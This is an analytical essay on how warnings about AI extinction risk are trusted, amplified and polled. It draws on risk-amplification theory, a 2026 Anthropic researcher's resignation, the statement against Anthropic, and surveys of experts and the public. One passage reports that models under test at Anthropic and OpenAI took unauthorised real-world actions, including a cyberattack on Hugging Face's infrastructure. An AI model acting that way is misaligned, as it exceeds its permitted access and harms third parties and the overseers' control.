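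There is some evidence that warning about AI can harm the company that does it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported that Anthropic told investors before its first public share sale that its positions on AI regulation and safety could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company listed possible investigations and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff, but expected to keep speaking out. Companies have to disclose risks like these, and their lawyers tend to list as many as possible, so the filing does not show how large the harm is. Some of Anthropic's disputes with the US government also have little to do with extinction. But the filing is better evidence than an interview, because misleading investors can bring legal penalties.

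The warnings also began long before the share sale. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records that Dario Amodei and three other Anthropic leaders signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. A publicity stunt for investors is unlikely to have started three years early, although a long-term branding strategy might have. Advertising is a weaker explanation when employees resign to warn the public, as Fortune (2026) reports an Anthropic researcher did that September, because they give up a salary and have no product to promote.

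There are also strong reasons to be suspicious of AI companies that warn about their own products. A warning that a product might overpower humanity implies that it is extremely capable, and investors may pay more attention to the capability than to the danger. A reputation for caution can help a company attract researchers who worry about AI and customers who want a careful supplier. A large company that asks for regulation may also get rules that it can afford to follow but smaller rivals cannot. A company can benefit in these ways even if its leaders sincerely believe their warnings.

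### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The center had also organised the 2023 statement that Anthropic's leaders signed. The signatories of the new statement declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI systems while warning that such systems could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the organisers' newsletter.

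The signatories include Nate Soares, who runs an institute that has long warned of extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Thomas Dietterich, who had objected to the questions in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, also signed. They evidently disagree about the danger. If trust depends on shared values, a company can lose the trust of people with opposite values at the same time. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute criticizes Anthropic for a different reason, saying it worries too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm its products do now.

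Some of the charges are easy to check. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reported the Center's claims that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and that in February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Anyone can compare these claims with the company's filing and successive versions of its safety policy. Other charges depend on judgments about motive. The statement refers to lobbying for "self-serving regulation", a phrase that both opponents of regulation and supporters of a pause can endorse. The Center, however, accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Some signatories, including founders of other AI companies, have interests of their own, which is a reason to check their claims as well as Anthropic's.

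Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is probably coming whatever it does, so it is better for developers who care about safety to lead than for others to. On this view, pausing alone would only let less careful rivals overtake. The argument is coherent, so racing does not prove the warnings insincere. But a company that cared only about winning could make the same argument and behave the same way. A promise to stop even if rivals continued would have helped outsiders tell a sincere company from that one, so Anthropic lost some of the best evidence of its good faith by giving the promise up, even if its reasons were sound.

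Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that the share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion. Investors can expect a company to make money without thinking it safe, so the sale is weak evidence of trust. But it gives Anthropic's leaders a larger financial interest, which listeners can take into account. On balance, the evidence that the leaders mean their warnings is fairly good, and much better than the evidence that they could control the systems they warn about. A listener can reasonably take the warning seriously without accepting the company's assurance that it is the right one to build the technology.

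### What would earn trust

The citizens' board in Slovic's experiment impressed students because it let outsiders shut the plant down, so students did not have to rely on the managers' good intentions. An AI company could try to earn trust in a similar way by saying in advance which test results would make it halt a project, letting outsiders run the tests, and giving someone else the authority to enforce the halt.

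Voluntary pledges are weaker because a company can withdraw them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a wider retreat from such pledges. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their AI but gradually reversed those bans.

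The index is one kind of outside check. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Anthropic came first of nine companies with a C+, and no company got an A in any category. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, later signed the statement against Anthropic, which is consistent with the ranking because the best of nine companies may still not be safe. The index's graders rely on public data and what the companies choose to provide, and they have to decide what counts as safe. The French company Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalised open-source efforts like its own. An inspector with access to the systems would know more than these graders, though people could still dispute the inspector's standards.

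Disclosing interests helps listeners decide how much to discount what they hear. Executives and researchers can say whether they own shares in an AI company, campaigners can say who funds them, and academics can say who pays for their computing. But in an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure therefore works best alongside claims that others can check.

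Confidence depends on past performance, and a record of corrected errors comes closest to that. Nobody can build such a record by avoiding catastrophes that have never happened, but people who warn and people who reassure both make smaller predictions that can be checked. According to the Future of Life Institute's record of company warnings, Amodei warned Congress in 2023 that AI could enable the creation of biological weapons within two to three years. That period is over, so Anthropic could publish an account of how far the prediction came true, what evidence it rests on and what the company got wrong. Those who dismissed the warning at the time could do the same.

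## How society amplifies or mutes a risk, and the AI warnings of September 2026

Most people hear warnings about AI secondhand, from a journalist, a senator or a friend who decides what to repeat and what to leave out. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to describe this whole chain. They were puzzled that events which technical experts consider minor can alarm a whole country, while hazards that reliably kill people attract little interest. Slovic was one of the eight authors, and the framework combines the psychometric findings with what sociologists and anthropologists had learned about groups and institutions.

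### From an event to its ripples

The chain starts with a risk event, which brings a hazard to people's attention. It might be an accident, a chemical leak or the discovery of contaminated soil. News of the event travels as signals. Kasperson and colleagues took the word "amplification" from communications theory, where it covers both strengthening a signal and weakening it (also called attenuation).

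A single message can carry several kinds of meaning. A report on a factory might include a measurement of its emissions, an inference that they threaten health, a judgment that they exceed the legal limit, and a symbol such as "big business", which suggests who is to blame. Anyone who passes the report on can change any of these parts. Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or removing such symbols may be the most powerful way to strengthen or weaken a message.

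In risk research, "amplification stations" are the people and organisations that pass a message on, including the scientists who assess a risk, the agencies that manage it, the news media, campaign groups, and people's friends and colleagues. A station can change a message twice, once in interpreting it and again in retelling it. The changes may begin with the scientists. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a pesticide used on soil and grain. The public was worried about food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those, although it knew that people also breathed in the chemical from leaded petrol. Journalists and politicians therefore heard from the start about contaminated food and water, but not about the air.

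Four attributes of information about a hazard affect how strongly people respond. The first is volume, since repeated stories draw attention to the hazard and revive memories of earlier failures, even if the coverage is accurate and balanced. The second is dispute, because people who watch experts argue may conclude that nobody understands the danger. The third is dramatization, which makes an event easier to remember and imagine. The fourth is symbolism, since a word like "nuclear" can bring to mind mushroom clouds that the speaker never mentioned.

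In the framework, people then interpret the information through four pathways. Individuals rely on mental shortcuts and their own values. Political and social groups take up the issue, which brings in recruits and hardens opinions. People also consider an event's signal value, meaning what it reveals about a danger beyond the harm it did. Finally, a place, product or company can acquire a stigma that makes people avoid it.

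These responses have secondary effects, such as lost sales, higher insurance costs, protests and new regulation. Other people react to those effects in turn, and the consequences spread further. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first. Then worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25 per cent, regardless of producer.

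### Three Mile Island and radon

The standard example of amplification is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which part of a reactor core melted. Kasperson and colleagues thought the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone. But the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation, increased opposition to nuclear power and reduced the operation of reactors around the world. It may also have made people more worried about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering.

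All four attributes of information were present at Three Mile Island. The sociologist Allan Mazur argued that the sheer quantity of coverage helped shape the issue. Experts disagreed in public. The most dramatic report was that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days, and nuclear power readily brought nuclear weapons to mind. The accident also had high signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people understand trains, but a small accident in a system they don't understand suggests that worse ones are coming.

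After the accident, operators in many countries shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks. This secondary effect may have made reactors more dangerous, because shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest stages of operation.

Indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, is an example of attenuation. The Environmental Protection Agency attributes about 21,000 American lung cancer deaths a year to it. Kasperson and colleagues list it with smoking and driving without a seat belt as a serious, well-documented hazard that draws little public interest. The four attributes may explain why. Radon produces few news stories, since its victims die one at a time, years after exposure. There is no dramatic accident to film and no company to blame, and a house is a symbol of safety. Some attenuation is necessary, because nobody could pay full attention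 to every hazard and still get through the day, but it also means that some people die of dangers they could have fixed.

As with radon, there is no AI catastrophe to photograph. But AI resembles nuclear power in that most people don't understand the technology and films have given it powerful symbols.

### Amplified compared with what?

In 1988 commentaries on the framework, Steve Rayner and Arie Rip both worried that calling a public reaction "amplified" implies that the risk has a true size, which the public has exaggerated. Kasperson and colleagues had denied this, writing that there is no "true" risk for society to distort. In their view, public reaction can even correct a technical estimate that counts only deaths and leaves out harms such as lost trust.

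The denial is not entirely convincing, because the paper starts by contrasting public concern with experts' assessments. That contrast is tolerable for radon, where experts roughly agree, but not for AI, where they don't. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, so someone who puts it at 10 per cent has an amplified view compared with the median and an attenuated one compared with the mean. It is safer to say only that the signal is amplified, because anyone can measure, without knowing how large the risk is, how many people a warning reached, how often the media repeated it and which of its conditions were kept when it was repeated.

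The other main objection is that the framework describes public responses better than it predicts them. Kasperson and colleagues wrote that whether such a theory could predict public responses "must await the test of time". The framework has so many stations, attributes and pathways that researchers can easily explain any outcome afterwards. They can attribute panic over an alarming report to its drama, and indifference to filtering by the stations. The framework will remain a good checklist of where to look, and not a theory, until researchers test it properly by scoring events on its attributes as they happen and then seeing whether the scores predict the size of the reaction.

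### Statements in place of accidents

Most of the events in the 1988 paper are accidents or discoveries of pollution. *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence* (2019), by Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman, applied the framework to AI, using Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018. It found that people who associated AI with risk mostly had existential risk in mind, and that this association became popular from the last quarter of 2014. No disaster had occurred, but well-known experts had begun warning about AI in public. Neri and Cozman concluded that experts rather than accidents had driven the public's perception of AI as a risk.

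This makes it harder to separate the event from the stations that amplify or mute it. Scientists who comment on a reactor leak are interpreting something that happened outside their profession, but when a scientist says that AI may kill everyone, the statement is the event, and other scientists' comments are both interpretations of it and further events. The finding comes from one platform, Twitter, whose users were never typical of the public, and posts there show what people chose to write about rather than what they believed. A 2025 Korean study fits the framework better because it looked at news and public comments together, which lets researchers compare what the media transmit with how the audience responds.

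Neri and Cozman's conclusion may also have become less true by September 2026, because AI systems had begun to cause incidents themselves. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reported that models being tested at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions in the real world that summer, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face's infrastructure. These incidents killed nobody, but they had the signal value of a small accident in a poorly understood system.

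### The resignation of 8 September

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a post on X. Coxon had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In the post, Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself, and said that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

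Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes from his reply: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account.

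The 1988 paper lists the resignation of regulators or corporate officials "in conscience" among events with potentially high signal value. The public takes such a resignation as a sign that the managers are concealing the risks and cannot be trusted. The post fits this well. According to Harici (2026), a Turkish news site, Coxon also wrote that executives who sound cautious in public express the same fears in private.

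In other ways the case was weaker than the category suggests. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called Coxon a "whistleblower", a word that implies hidden wrongdoing. But in the interview, Coxon reported never having seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and worried instead about what the pressure to race would lead to. Coxon had also been at the company for only four months and was not an official.

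The message was not new either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four earlier resignations or mass statements since 2023 that made a similar point, most of them by more senior people. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, had put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei's published estimate was 10 to 25 per cent. A listener who knew those figures learned little from Hubinger's. But Coxon's post was viewed far more often than earlier announcements. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million in two days. Coxon's post had been seen more than 70 million times when PBS News Hour reported it on 9 September. Forlini (2026) put the figure at over 150 million the next afternoon, in a commentary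 complaining that the post left people unsure what to do. These figures count how often the post appeared on a screen, so far fewer people must have read and remembered it.

All of these events fall in the same row of the 1988 table, yet one of them reached up to 150 times as many screens as another. Nobody could have used the framework to predict which one would spread more. If the post had been ignored, the same list of attributes would have explained that too, since its author was junior and its message was old.

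One of Lichtenberg's two explanations for the reach is that the audience was already receptive. Polls had found majority opposition to new data centres since about February or March 2026, and a Reuters/Ipsos survey found 77 per cent of respondents worried about higher electricity prices. People already angry at AI companies may have been quicker to believe the worst of them, though objecting to electricity bills is very different from fearing extinction.

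The other explanation is a cascade. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it, and they keep hearing it because it seems plausible. A related idea, the information cascade, has a simple mathematical form. Suppose everyone starts at even odds that a danger is real, and each person has a private hint that is right two times in three. Each hint that the danger is real doubles the odds. If the first two people both say it is real, a third person who hears them faces odds of 4 to 1. Even if the third person's own hint points the other way, the odds are still 2 to 1, so they also say the danger is real. Everyone after them does the same, so their endorsements add no evidence beyond the first two.

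Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is no reason to believe or disbelieve Coxon. The endorsements from Hubinger, Marks and Benton deserve more weight than millions of reposts because all three know the work from the inside. But they work for the same company and have presumably seen much of the same evidence, so their endorsements are not three independent checks.

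### How the estimate changed as people repeated it

Coxon described what other people believe could happen and gave no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability for a period that ends in 2036. Journalists soon blended the two claims. The table compares the original posts with three retellings: the headline of The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026), the CBS News headline about a "more than 10% chance", and an opinion poll report, *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Chinese service of Sputnik, the Russian state news agency.

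| Version | Who believes it | Chance | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post | the people building AI | none given ("could") | by the end of the decade |
| Hubinger's reply | Hubinger personally | more than 10 per cent | within the next decade |
| The New Indian Express, headline | a researcher, backed by a "safety executive" | none given ("could") | by "decade-end" |
| CBS News, headline | one researcher | more than 10 per cent | none given |
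| Sputnik, report | two Anthropic employees | 10 per cent | within ten years |

The New Indian Express's headline makes it look as if Hubinger endorsed the earlier deadline. The article, from the news agency AFP, gives both periods correctly, but many people read only headlines. If the danger were the same every year, a 10 per cent chance over ten years would mean about a 4.4 per cent chance by the end of 2030. Someone who attaches Hubinger's 10 per cent to Coxon's date therefore more than doubles the estimated near-term risk. The danger probably isn't constant, though, because it depends on systems that do not exist yet.

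Sputnik reported one person's "more than 10 per cent" as a flat 10 per cent from two people, which lowered the estimate and made it seem more widely shared. Harici wrote that Hubinger had estimated the figure "previously", when Hubinger actually gave it in reply to the post, so it reads like independent support. Stanciuc similarly erred in calling the estimate "unprompted", although the same article noted that it was personal. The date of the resignation also varies between sources. Nolan put it on Monday, while copies of the post embedded in foreign news sites are dated 9 September, probably because of time zones.

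The condition most easily lost was a reassuring one, which none of the retellings in the table includes. AFP reported that Hubinger described the risk from current models as "low", so the 10 per cent refers to more advanced systems that companies have yet to build. Qualifications can vanish even if nobody intends to mislead. If each person who repeats a story has an 80 per cent chance of keeping a qualification, the qualification has about a 33 per cent chance of surviving five retellings (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

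Harici also supplied a symbol by noting that James Cameron's film *The Terminator* set the war between humans and machines in 2029. Readers could picture killer robots without Coxon or Hubinger mentioning them.

The dispute differed from the one at Three Mile Island, where the public watched experts contradict one another. This time, the people best placed to deny Coxon's charge confirmed that AI developers believe their technology could kill everyone. Experts remain as divided as before on whether that belief is correct. News reports that moved quickly from "they believe it" to "it could happen" made it look as if insiders agreed on that question too.

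### Replies and secondary effects

By the middle of September, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were amplifying the warning, although companies that manage a hazard usually try to mute warnings about it. The two companies did not immediately answer AFP's requests for comment, but The Express Tribune reported that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for slowing the development of advanced AI. On the Sunday before Coxon's resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that racing towards self-improving AI was risky, and he favoured both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. Yet on the day Coxon resigned, according to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, which gave people who already distrusted company leaders another reason to doubt them.

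President Trump tried to mute the warning. He dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence and opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage. It is unclear how many people he persuaded. In a September poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 67 per cent of American adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Slightly under half thought it highly important for the government to prioritise competing with China, while about eight in ten thought it highly important to keep AI under human control.

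Other politicians took up the warning. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and comprehensive testing. In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg considers this reaction faster and more bipartisan than the reaction to any earlier warning. However, these were mostly remarks and proposals, and some of the work behind them had probably begun before the resignation. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter asking the US government to support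 tools for pacing development.

International institutions also acted as stations. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. It includes *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary. Because the monitor lists a resignation alongside events in which AI systems did something, a researcher who later counts the entries could mistake growing alarm for a growing number of accidents.

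Signal value and group politics are the easiest of the framework's four response pathways to see in these events. Mental shortcuts presumably also played a part, since a vivid sentence about everybody dying is easy to recall, but nobody measured this. Stigma is less evident, because people avoid stigmatised products and more than a billion people still use AI. The companies might instead be stigmatised as employers. Coxon left the industry altogether and urged other researchers to consider what the next few years would feel like.

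If many researchers left the AI companies, the warning could change the hazard itself, as the safety checks after Three Mile Island did. It might reduce the hazard or increase it. A shortage of researchers could slow the race, but those most worried about safety are the most likely to leave, and the companies would then build the same systems with less cautious staff. Legislation could also have either effect. A pause would give safety research more time if all developers observed it, but if it bound only some of them, it might let the others get ahead.

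### What the polls measured

Pollsters are amplification stations too. On 10 September, two days after the resignation, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked people in Britain whether that prospect was realistic. Being asked such a question gives respondents the impression that the idea is worth having an opinion about, and the results then become news.

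The firm Public First conducted the most widely reported American poll online for Politico on 13–15 September, surveying 2,064 adults with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Seventeen per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate, a total of 63 per cent. Another 15 per cent saw a small risk and 7 per cent saw none. The Express Tribune rounded 63 per cent up to "about two-thirds", and Common Dreams changed "see a risk" to "fear". Landymore's headline described most Americans as "terrified", although Public First had asked people to judge the danger, not to say how they felt.

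Three other polls included similar questions. YouGov surveyed British adults in December 2025. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presented an early-summer poll of American voters for the magazine The Argument. The Quinnipiac University Poll published its results on 30 September.

| Poll | When | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Britain | December 2025 | 1,287 adults | 75% concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity |
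| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | 27% think human extinction from AI likely |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity |
| Quinnipiac | published 30 September 2026 | US adults | 73% concerned that AI could threaten human survival |

Calling a risk "moderate" is a much weaker claim than calling extinction "likely", so the two middle rows don't show that belief in an AI apocalypse more than doubled over the summer. Three-quarters of British adults were already concerned nine months before Coxon resigned, so the viral post isn't needed to explain a similar figure in America afterwards.

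Jain's headline has its own problem, because voters can care about an issue without ranking it in their top two. Only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25 per cent thought extinction likely without naming it. Still, these figures mean that only about 2 per cent of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI that high, which fits how few people act on the belief.

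Measuring whether opinion moved requires comparing answers to the same question over time. Some of these comparisons show rising worry. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported it in Britain in the week of the warnings, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported it in the United States from a poll on 18–21 September.

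A broader measure hardly moved. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The March figure was 55 per cent, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). If each poll questioned 1,000 people, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about four points, so the two-point fall is not evidence of a change in opinion. The same measure had risen by 11 points in the year before March, though no warning in that period reached nearly as many people as Coxon's.

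These results can all be right. The Quinnipiac question is about daily life, and the September warnings about extinction gave people no reason to change their minds about whether AI helps with homework or threatens their jobs.

Opinions about what to do also depend heavily on the options that pollsters offer. When Politico's poll offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48 per cent chose a pause and 31 per cent chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents the September poll that Ortutay and Sanders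 also describe, in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. Support for slowing down is therefore broad, but a pause was the most popular answer only when the question left out the middle option.

### Why the polls cannot show cause

Even where worry clearly rose, the polls cannot show that Coxon's resignation caused it, because too much else happened in the same few weeks. AI systems had broken into real companies' networks over the summer, the heads of the largest AI companies were asking for a slowdown, and candidates in the midterm elections were arguing about data centres. Each of these could have raised concern on its own. The resignation may also have raised concern mainly through them, for instance by prompting journalists to revisit the summer's incidents.

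There was no comparison group either. The post got 150 million views and then days of television coverage. Few Americans heard nothing about it, and those few probably differ from everyone else in how much they follow the news. Comparing people who saw the post with people who did not would have the same problem as comparing AI users with non-users, because people already worried about AI are more likely to come across such posts and remember them.

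A survey that happened to be under way on 8 September would provide better evidence. Researchers could compare people who answered on the 7th with people who answered on the 9th, when almost nothing else had changed, provided that the two groups were alike in age, politics and other respects. Interviewing the same people again in November would show whether any increase in worry lasted. Without such a comparison, the fairest reading is that the warnings reached an audience that was already uneasy, probably made some people more worried about catastrophe for a while, and changed their view of AI in daily life very little.

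## Why experts and the public judge AI risk differently

Coxon's warning won support from other researchers at Anthropic, but in surveys, AI experts as a group are much more hopeful about AI than the public is. Laypeople similarly ranked nuclear power as much riskier than experts did in Slovic's 1987 comparison. The similarity is limited because those risk experts mostly based their judgments on the same death statistics, whereas AI experts have no such statistics and disagree sharply about the chance of a catastrophe.

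### How far apart the two groups are

The largest comparison is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The adults belonged to a panel that Pew recruits at random from home addresses. To find experts, the researchers listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and emailed those living in the United States. Nobody has reliable figures on who works in the field, so the expert results describe only the people who replied. The two rows on major harm come from *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*, a chapter of the same study.

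| Answer | Experts (%) | Public (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 56 | 17 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15 | 51 |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76 | 24 |
| AI is likely to cause major harm to humans | 20 | 35 |
| AI is unlikely to cause major harm to humans | 46 | 18 |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70 | 66 |
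| Highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55 | 55 |

Experts and the public differed most about AI's benefits. Experts worried about false information and bias as much as the public did. Fifty-six per cent of experts and about six in ten adults were more afraid that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The survey item closest to catastrophe was "major harm to humans", but that could also mean mass unemployment.

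*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), a smaller survey of 76 academics and industry professionals and 212 members of the public, mostly Europeans, found a gap in the same direction. In 2025, 83 per cent of the public and 46 per cent of the practitioners thought AI's effect on society was negative. For the future, the figures were 77 and 51 per cent. Participants came from mailing lists, Reddit and a website where users fill in one another's surveys, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, about half of these practitioners expected AI to do net harm, compared with 15 per cent of Pew's experts. Some of the difference is probably because Pew let people answer that the effects would be equally positive and negative, which 23 per cent of its experts did.

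The most detailed comparison is a German study, *Misalignments in AI Perception*. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) wrote 71 short predictions about what AI will do within ten years and asked 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic experts, most of them in Germany or the Netherlands, to rate 15 each. On average, the experts thought the predictions were more likely to come true, less risky and more useful than the public did.

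Contrary to the averages, the experts saw more risk than the public did in 17 of the 71 predictions. These include AI deciding how wars are fought, watching people's behaviour in public and favouring certain groups. Most are harms that people cause with AI or that researchers have already observed. The public saw more risk in AI becoming conscious, more intelligent than humans or uncontrollable. The table shows some of the averages converted back to the original six-point scale, whose midpoint is 3.5.

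| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Risk, experts | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| is beyond human control | 2.9 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| determines warfare | 4.5 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| is misused by criminals | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.2 |

The public rated the destruction of humanity 1.4 points more likely than the experts did, one of the largest gaps in that direction among the 71 predictions. Only about 25 experts rated each prediction, but a gap this large is too large to put down to chance.

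Careless answering may explain some of the gap between experts and the public. On a scale from negative (1) to positive (6), the public gave the destruction of humanity an average of 2.4, and experts gave it 1.5. Hardly anyone can think it only moderately bad, so many people probably ticked boxes near the middle. If the two groups in fact find extinction equally bad, this habit pulled the public's average almost halfway from 1.5 to the midpoint of 3.5. For likelihood, experts gave an average of 1.6 and the public 3.0. The same pull would raise the experts' 1.6 to about 2.5, more than half of the way to the public's average.

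### A divided profession

The AI Impacts project has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and found them divided. In its 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 per cent, but roughly 40 per cent of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Severin Field's paper also gives the most extreme estimates, which range from below 1 per cent, by the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

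Field surveyed 111 experts, most of them academics. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. It is reasonable to hold both views, because a danger can deserve attention and still be exaggerated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the claim that the risks are overstated, academics 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, and only a tenth of the people Field emailed replied.

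University College London's survey of more than 4,000 researchers seems to show that researchers are calmer about AI. It included the open question "What worries you most about AI?", and Karanam sorted 3,718 answers by topic. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 per cent, then misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Existential risk made up 3.4 per cent.

This result is compatible with the AI Impacts figures because the two surveys measure different things. Someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance but considers widespread misinformation certain may well name misinformation as the main problem. Up to about 10 per cent of answers concerned dangers related to extinction, including alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0) and disempowerment (1.0). Some respondents who named malicious use may also have been thinking of engineered pandemics. The survey is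 good evidence that few researchers consider extinction the main problem with AI, but poor evidence of how likely they think it is.

The newest and most alarming of these surveys is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks. They estimated that if organisations and governments carried on as they were, 18 of the risks would each have at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Even assuming that governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the experts put five risks above 10 per cent and none below 5 per cent.

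### Whether they mean the same thing by "risk"

The simplest explanation for such disagreements is that people are answering different questions, and it works well for disagreements between surveys. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. Hurricane Katrina would qualify because it cost more than $100 billion. Under this definition, even false information had an estimated 12.8 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

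Earlier forecasting tournaments set the threshold for catastrophe at about 800 million deaths, and their estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. The highest is about a sixtieth of the Delphi panel's top figure. The different definitions may not explain the whole gap, because the participants also differed, but a journalist who puts both numbers under the heading "AI catastrophe" will make experts seem to disagree more than they do.

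The results also depend on who answers which question. The Delphi panellists estimated probabilities only for risks within their own expertise, and people who have spent years on a danger may take it more seriously than their colleagues. When all the panellists chose their top three concerns from the full list, no risk got more than 27 per cent. Overreliance on AI came eighth in that vote but only twentieth by severity.

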